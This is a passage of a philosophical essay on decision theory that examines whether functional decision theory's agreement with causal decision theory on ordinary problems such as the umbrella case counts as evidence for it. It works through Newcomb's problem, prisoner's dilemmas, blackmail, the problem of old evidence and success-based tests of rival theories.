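MacAskill makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. He might know what she has done in the past. Or he might have painted the transparent box green, her favourite colour, so that she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs or models her reasoning, so FDT treats the link between her choice and the prediction as a mere correlation. She takes both boxes, as she did when the predictor went by eye colour.

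MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. He means it as an objection, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But if he is right, FDT also agrees with CDT more often than Soares's examples suggest. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) defends a related view about choices under genetic influence, that causal theories agree even with "epistemic" ones once both are properly qualified.

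Statistics about a group can still depend slightly on how its members reason. Suppose an insurer bases a young driver's premium on her age group's past claims, and careless driving adds $200 a year to a person's expected claims. Suppose also that 5% of the group decide how to drive by exactly the same reasoning as she does. If that reasoning had always favoured care, her premium would be $10 lower. An FDT agent counts the $10 when deciding how to drive and a CDT agent doesn't, but this would change the decision only if it was already close.

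### Effects that CDT already counts

Many supposed examples of Newcomb-like problems in social life depend on the later effects of an act. A shopkeeper who gives the right change keeps his customers, and a victim who pays a blackmailer encourages further demands. Reputation, repetition and signalling all matter because of such effects, which a CDT agent takes into account. To isolate the disagreement, Schwarz stipulates that the blackmail victim in his example is certain never to face a similar situation again.

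Real cases usually mix the two kinds of link. Arbital discusses a central bank that wants traders to believe it won't rescue reckless banks. When a large bank is about to fail, rescuing it looks better than letting it fail. A rescue would lead traders to expect another, and CDT counts that effect. Arbital argues that this effect may not be the whole link, because traders also try to work out how the directors reason. Only the rest of the link can make FDT and CDT disagree.

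Facial expressions are similar. A causal theorist can say that an expression is itself an act, so the agent should control it. Arbital replies that most of us can't control our expressions well enough to hide what we are going to do.

| What other people respond to | Does CDT count it? | Does FDT count it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does now, which they will remember | yes | yes |
| Her nationality, age or past behaviour | no | no, unless it depends on the same reasoning |
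| Their sense of how she is going to decide | no | yes, if it depends on her reasoning |

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma "arguably come up a lot" and did so throughout our evolution. But he thinks one can handle them by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about.

In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman called Twinky and her clone must each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimize the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either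 way. Silence is never worse and may be better, so she has good reason to stay silent under CDT. If she cared half as much about the clone as about herself, she would stay silent only if she thought the clone had more than about a 42% chance of staying silent.

Pride works the same way against blackmail, but the victim may need a great deal of it. If exposure would cost her $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000, she will refuse to pay only if defying him is worth more than $999,000 to her.

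Preferences such as pride and concern for others don't reproduce FDT's advice exactly, because they apply whether or not anyone has made a prediction. A proud agent defies a blackmailer who would have threatened her whatever he expected her to do, while a selfish FDT agent pays him. Someone who cares about her fellow prisoner may stay silent even if the other prisoner reasons nothing like her, whereas a selfish FDT agent would confess. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but if he were designing an agent for our world, he would still build a CDT agent who cares about others.

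*Decision theory and metaphysics* also argues that we can do without a new theory of choice, because in practice all the recommendations of theories like FDT follow from a mundane "commitment theory". The 2026 essay on commitment took the same approach to Bomb.

People's cooperation doesn't show that they follow FDT, or that the theories disagree about the problems they face. Arbital suggests that people in the Ultimatum Game behave more like its logical agents than like causal ones, but a CDT responder who hates unfair treatment enough will also turn down a low offer.

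### How strong the links are

Philosophers who have looked for realistic cases have found few. Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that Arif Ahmed rejects most proposed examples and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The talk abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* also argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the description. Schwarz is less sceptical. He points out that an agent faces Newcomb's problem as long as she *believes* that someone has predicted her choice, even if no one has.

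These are judgments about examples, and so are Soares's and MacAskill's claims about what is common. To measure the links, researchers could have strangers talk for half an hour, predict each other's choices in a one-off game, and then play it in private. They could compare these predictions with those of people who knew only the players' ages, nationalities and past choices. If the people who had talked did no better, there would be little sign that they could read how their partners decide. If they did better, that still wouldn't prove subjunctive dependence, because a face can also reveal a mood or an upbringing that doesn't depend on the decision. Researchers would then have to compare the players' accuracy with the accuracy the payoffs require, which was about 65% in Topper's simulated prisoner's dilemma.

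The nearest thing to data in this debate is an informal experiment by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, which Arbital describes. He invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by letter, without conferring. Each cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. Each defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Universal cooperation would therefore pay $57 each, and universal defection $19. Hofstadter hinted heavily that the players were all about equally bright. Five of the first seven defected, and in the end fourteen defected and six cooperated. (Arbital prints the final figures the wrong way round.)

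The first seven replies predicted the final result well, and Arbital treats this as evidence that people belong to groups who reason alike. But they may have predicted it only in the way that early tosses of a biased coin predict later ones. Even if some players did reason alike, the group would have to be large to change FDT's advice. If k players make the same choice and nobody else cooperates, each of them gets 3(k − 1) dollars by cooperating and $19 by defecting, so cooperating earns more only if k is at least 8. If six players outside the group cooperate, k must be at least 10. Arbital estimates that the early replies would justify a player in believing that her choice was correlated with those of about two of the remaining thirteen, and agrees that this is too few. FDT therefore probably recommends defecting here, as CDT does.

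With other payoffs, a much weaker link is enough. Arbital also describes a two-player game in which each player gets $100 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $101 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating gains an agent $99 if the other player reasons as she does, and otherwise costs her $1 whatever the other player does. An FDT agent therefore cooperates if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the other player's reasoning matches hers.

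## Does agreement count as evidence for the new theories?

Proofs that FDT or UDT agrees with CDT on ordinary problems give us reason to believe the new theory only if verdicts on particular cases count as evidence. Philosophers often treat them as evidence. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that examples from Arif Ahmed support EDT, and that we therefore need a new theory "to get all cases right". On this approach, a theory of choice has to fit our firm judgment that the woman with no forecast should take her umbrella, much as a theory of the planets has to fit the observations.

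The likelihood ratio compares how well a piece of data supports two theories. It is the probability of the data if one theory is correct divided by its probability if the other is, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. FDT and CDT both imply that the woman should take the umbrella, so the ratio is 1. If someone gives CDT a credence of 0.5 and FDT a credence of 0.2, the odds are 5 to 2 in favor of CDT both before and after considering the umbrella. Adding more ordinary cases doesn't change the odds, because each case only multiplies them by 1.

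The umbrella case does count against theories that get it wrong. Suppose the woman gives 0.1 of her remaining credence to theories like alphabetical decision theory, under which she would leave the umbrella at home. When she rules these out, her credence rises to about 0.56 in CDT and about 0.22 in FDT, but the odds between them are still 5 to 2.

Agreement also helps defend FDT against the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this begs the question unless we have independent evidence that a theory is bad, as we do with alphabetical decision theory. If FDT had told the woman to leave her umbrella at home, the causal theorist would have had that evidence.

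### Finding out that FDT passes

People already knew that they should take umbrellas when rain is likely enough, and the proofs show that FDT implies this. Clark Glymour raised a puzzle about this kind of evidence in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). If a person is already certain of a fact, taking it into account again can't change her credences, so it seems that old facts can never support new theories. Yet sometimes they do, as in the case of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and the discrepancy is about 43 seconds of arc a century. When Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in 1915, physicists counted it as strong evidence for his theory.

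Daniel Garber proposed a solution in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). In 1915, physicists learned the logical fact that Einstein's theory implies the old observation. People can't see all the consequences of a theory at once, so discovering one can reasonably change how much they believe the theory.

Here is an invented illustration. A philosopher has read the definition of FDT but hasn't worked out what it implies about ordinary problems. Her credences are 0.2 in FDT, 0.5 in CDT and 0.3 in other theories. She is sure that FDT gives the right verdicts on ordinary problems if it is the correct theory. If it is mistaken, she thinks it gives them anyway with probability q. When she learns that it does give them, her credence in FDT becomes

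0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| | Before | Passes, q = 0.5 | Passes, q = 0.95 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.625 |
| Others | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

If q is 0.5, passing the test is surprising and supports FDT considerably, but if q is 0.95, passing adds almost no support. Failing would still have ruled FDT out in the second case.

q should probably be close to 1 for FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares built the theory from CDT's equation by moving the intervention from the act to the function that produces the act. Anyone who knew this could have expected FDT to pass even if it was mistaken. Einstein had less reason to be confident about Mercury, because an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 seconds when he and Michele Besso tried it on the same problem in 1913.

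A reader may have started with a lower q for UDT, because it isn't obvious that an agent who never updates will respond sensibly to a forecast. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill thought he had found a failure of this kind in a choice between sandwiches. A reader who believed him and then read Demski's reply should have become more confident in the new theories, but only by regaining the confidence she had lost because of MacAskill's example.

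### Other rules that also pass

One could make up a rule that follows CDT except when a prediction of your choice has affected what you stand to gain, and then chooses the alphabetically first option. This rule agrees with CDT on every ordinary problem. In Newcomb's problem it recommends "both boxes" over "one box", as CDT does. In Bomb it recommends "Left" over "Right", as FDT does, and in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, "cooperate" over "defect". Renaming the options could reverse any of these recommendations.

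Many different rules agree with CDT on ordinary problems. If we take ten Newcomb-like problems with two options each, we can combine CDT's ordinary verdicts with verdicts on those ten in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. All of the resulting rules pass the umbrella test, so we can't use the test to decide which to believe.

An advocate of FDT will answer that FDT is one rule, with no special clause for predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could do better than both CDT and EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, which would let her smoke in the smoking lesion and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT gives both verdicts without switching, and they describe their contribution as a single simple rule that needs no adjustment for each new problem.

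A rule with an arbitrary exception deserves a low credence from the start, which is a good reason to prefer FDT to the alphabetical patchwork. But this reason rests on simplicity, which doesn't clearly favour FDT over the established theories. CDT and EDT are also single rules, and EDT doesn't need a graph.

It is also uncertain how simple FDT will be once someone completes it. Suppose its advocates draw an arrow from the agent's decision to the predictor's forecast because they want her to take one box, and leave out an arrow to the clouds because they want her to take the umbrella. They would then be adjusting the graph instead of the rule. MacAskill says that without an account of these dependencies FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". This criticism is too harsh for problems like the umbrella, where nobody seriously disputes the arrows, but it is fairer for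 the problems that are supposed to set FDT apart.

### The comparison with physics

Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked. The philosopher Heinz Post argued in *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics* (1971) that an acceptable new theory should explain its predecessor's success by reducing to the old theory under the conditions in which experiments had confirmed it.

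Special relativity is a standard example. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, it is that product divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. For an airliner at 250 metres a second, the two values differ by about one part in three trillion. At four fifths of the speed of light, the relativistic momentum is two thirds larger than the Newtonian value.

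FDT is related to CDT in a similar way, even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.5 + e, so that e measures how much better it is than a coin toss. Taking both boxes is better than taking one by:

- under CDT: $1,000
- under FDT: $1,000 − $2,000,000 × e

As e shrinks to zero, FDT's figure approaches CDT's.

Agreeing with CDT on ordinary problems would not show that FDT is to CDT what Einstein's theory is to Newton's. Max Abraham's theory of the electron, a rival to relativity in the early 1900s, also gave Newton's results at low speeds, so those results could not decide between the two theories. Physicists had to measure very fast electrons to do that, and the early measurements seemed to favour Abraham.

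Decision theory has no close equivalent of those measurements. Newton's mechanics had two centuries of successful predictions behind it, whereas the support for CDT's ordinary verdicts is mostly that people find them right on reflection. One could check that people who follow forecasts stay drier, but that would support EDT as much as CDT. The obvious new prediction from FDT is that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem will do better. An experimenter with a good enough predictor could test this, but causal theorists already expect those agents to leave richer, so the result wouldn't surprise them.

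### What ordinary cases did for CDT

Even if agreement doesn't support FDT, it may remove some of the support for CDT. Many people find it obvious that an agent should consider only what her act will cause, and they probably learned this from ordinary cases. The student described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy should study because studying raises his chance of passing. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella should ignore the idea that leaving it at home might keep the rain away. FDT gives the same verdicts, so when a causal theorist cites such cases as a reason to take both boxes, the evidence fits both theories equally well.

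The smoking lesion is another case where FDT and CDT agree, since the agent smokes under both. People use it to show that causes matter and mere correlations don't, so if it counts against any theory, it counts against EDT.

How much the proof should change someone's view depends on how strongly she doubted that FDT could handle ordinary cases. In the table above, the philosopher with q at 0.5 had favored CDT partly because of this doubt. The proof removed that reason, so her odds on CDT against FDT fell from 5:2 to 5:4. With q at 0.95, she had hardly doubted FDT, so the proof changed her odds only slightly.

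A causal theorist can reply that if ordinary cases don't support CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, they don't support FDT's either. We have to decide on other grounds, some of which favour CDT.

One argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that doing so dominates taking one. An act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world fixed. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who can see into the opaque box from the far side. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the chooser takes both.

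Causal theorists allow dominance reasoning only when the act has no causal influence on which possibility is actual. This restriction blocks the student's argument for not studying but permits the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each decision theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed when comparing acts. An FDT agent holds fixed that the prediction nearly always matches her choice, and on that assumption, switching from one box to two makes her poorer. If one conditions on each act, as EDT does, refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking. They conclude that causal dominance only restates how CDT evaluates acts, so it can't be an independent argument for CDT.

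This seems right about the logic, but a person could still find causal dominance compelling before she had heard of any decision theory, and that intuition would then support CDT as other intuitions do. However, even some people who take both boxes doubt the principle. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, present counterexamples to causal dominance and call it false. They defend taking both boxes with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. So a causal theorist could give up the dominance argument and still defend taking both boxes.

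### Joyce's theorem

Representation theorems can also support CDT. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. One such condition is that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write as though the standard theories rested only on intuitions about cases, when those theories also rest on general arguments like these. He wants to know which of CDT's conditions on preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

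In 1999 James Joyce proved a theorem that leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. Joyce says that causal and evidential theorists can both use it, and that they disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can use it too, and present FDT as one more perspective. If they are right, the theorem fits all three theories and doesn't favor any of them, so we have another likelihood ratio of 1.

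Schwarz doubts that the theorem carries over, for two reasons:

- **Incoherent probabilities.** Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something. An FDT agent supposes that a function returns a value it doesn't in fact return, while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic implies that the function doesn't return that value, so she is certain of some premises and also certain that something they rule out is true.
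- **Acts that don't happen.** Joyce assumes that when an agent supposes an act, she supposes that it takes place. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. If the agent supposes that her function returns "refuse", she will probably receive no demand. The probability that she actually refuses one is then 0.0009, when it should be 1.

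The problem with acts that don't happen may disappear if the agent chooses among policies rather than acts, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. An agent can have a policy of refusing demands even if nobody ever sends her one. Choosing among policies doesn't help with the incoherence, which comes from supposing something impossible.

Until someone proves a suitable theorem for FDT, it lacks a kind of support that CDT has. But Joyce's theorem doesn't by itself support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it also covers EDT, which recommends taking one. A causal theorist who wants to argue from the axioms to taking both boxes still needs a reason to evaluate acts from the causal perspective.

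### Judging theories by their results

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes starting with results instead of axioms. He takes as one precedent the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered two people in separate rooms who each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so players who relied on it would choose at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling thought that if a rule is the best anyone can find for such a game, that makes it rational, however one explains it.

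Greene thinks a decision theorist should work like a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing, controls for the rest, and looks at the average effect. The theorist's experiments are thought experiments, so she works out the averages from the description of the problem. She assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and can think for as long as they need. She also excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they follow. Greene says that if someone poisoned everyone who took a flu treatment, the deaths wouldn't show that the treatment was ineffective.

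He thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have different experiments in mind:

| What the experiment varies | What it holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| The act | Only what the act is no evidence about | one box | both boxes | refrain |
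| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | one box | one box | smoke |

(The evidential experiment favours refraining only if the tickle defence fails.) When the experiment tests theories, it starts at the point where an agent could adopt one, normally before the prediction. Greene favours this version because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he expects the more rational one to do better.

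FDT gives the verdicts in the bottom row, but so far it is only one of several theories designed to give them. Greene also discusses Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent, who makes a plan and keeps to it. She takes one box if she hears about the prediction in time to make a plan, but both if she first hears about it when she sees the boxes.

Greene then considers Christopher Meacham's theory, in which the agent follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. On a causal reading, her choice depends on the probability t that she would have assigned then to the prediction still being in the future. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a strategy of taking one box gains about t × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if t is above about 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could say what t is. He suggests that FDT may avoid this difficulty because it evaluates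 choices by what depends on the agent's decision function, not by where she is in time. All of these theories pass the umbrella test.

### What agreement does in such a test

If we judge theories by their total results, agreement on ordinary problems matters because losses there could cancel FDT's gains elsewhere. Suppose an agent faces 999 ordinary problems and one Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent can expect $990,000 from Newcomb's problem and a CDT agent $11,000, so FDT is ahead by $979,000. FDT keeps that lead over the whole series because the two do equally well in the other 999. If FDT did $1,000 worse in each of those, CDT would be ahead overall.

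Agreement is then a premise in the argument for FDT, as it was in Yudkowsky's 2010 argument. The argument also needs the premise that FDT doesn't lose as much in other problems that aren't ordinary.

Whether that is true depends on which problems go into the test. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* describes an "inverse" Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only for agents who would take *both* boxes in the standard problem. Everyone then does best to take both boxes in the inverse problem. If the predictions are always right, the totals for the two problems are:

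- CDT: $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000
- FDT: $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000

One commenter replied that an FDT agent who knew both problems were coming would take both boxes in each and earn $1,002,000, the same as the CDT agent. Another proposed a third problem, with a box that is full only for people who would take one box in the standard problem. With that problem added, the FDT agent earns $2,002,000 and the CDT agent earns $1,003,000. One could presumably construct a series that favours almost any theory.

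Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the inverse problem as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Greene's conditions don't obviously exclude it, since the predictor rewards a choice regardless of the theory behind it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. He says that one theory is a better guide than another to the extent that it does better in the problems under study, but this standard doesn't settle which problems to study.

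Greene's approach can also count against FDT. He says that if a prediction was made before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have caused any part of the result, so an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced her. The same reasoning applies to Schwarz's Procreation. The daughter's theory has no effect on whether her father had a child, so the experiment can only compare daughters who already exist. Those who remain childless are happier, so FDT gives the worse advice on this test.

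### What "the most utility" means

MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what it means for a theory to get the most utility. Sometimes they discuss how well agents who follow FDT do in life, and sometimes an agent's average results when she faces the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they consider only fair problems, or count what the agent would have received in situations she isn't in.

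He thinks they are mostly looking for the best *decision procedure*, the method that would bring an agent the most utility if she used it. CDT and EDT are usually *criteria of rightness*, which state what makes an act the right one. His example is chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. If FDT is a procedure and CDT a criterion, it is odd to compare them as rivals.

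MacAskill also argues that which decision procedure is best depends on the world the agent is in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill answers that if his daughter faced Newcomb's problem and he knew what was in the boxes but she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

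Greene and MacAskill largely agree. Both distinguish which act has the best effects from which theory or disposition has them. They disagree about what makes an *act* rational. Greene proposes that the rational act is the one the most successful theory recommends. MacAskill, in his global version of CDT, judges the act separately from the disposition that led to it.

Demski's standard for UDT, the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior probabilities, is more exact. But an agent following UDT maximizes expected utility by those same probabilities, so a causal theorist will not accept the standard as a neutral test.

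Schwarz prefers to judge each theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that standard, selfish CDT agents generally do better. Among people who see a million dollars in the transparent Newcomb problem, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. An advocate of FDT would instead compare what the agents could expect before the prediction, when FDT agents could expect far more. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is better.

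In ordinary problems FDT and CDT tie on both tests, so such problems can't tell us which way of counting is correct.

Even if the two theories choose the same acts in ordinary problems, their results could differ if one takes more effort to follow. MacAskill says that he is glad not to run CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain could do the calculations at every moment, and that he mostly relies on rules of thumb. Greene allows for a version of his experiment that takes limited time and ability into account. Suppose, to invent a figure, that an FDT agent spends one cent's worth of effort in every decision looking out for predictors and copies. She then does slightly worse than a CDT agent in each ordinary problem. A gain of $979,000 from Newcomb's problem makes up for this only if she meets the problem at least once in about 98 million decisions. Someone who makes a hundred decisions a day for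 eighty years makes about three million, so she would need roughly a 3% chance of meeting it in her lifetime. Schwarz thinks that this kind of situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours", but Soares would count job interviews as examples.
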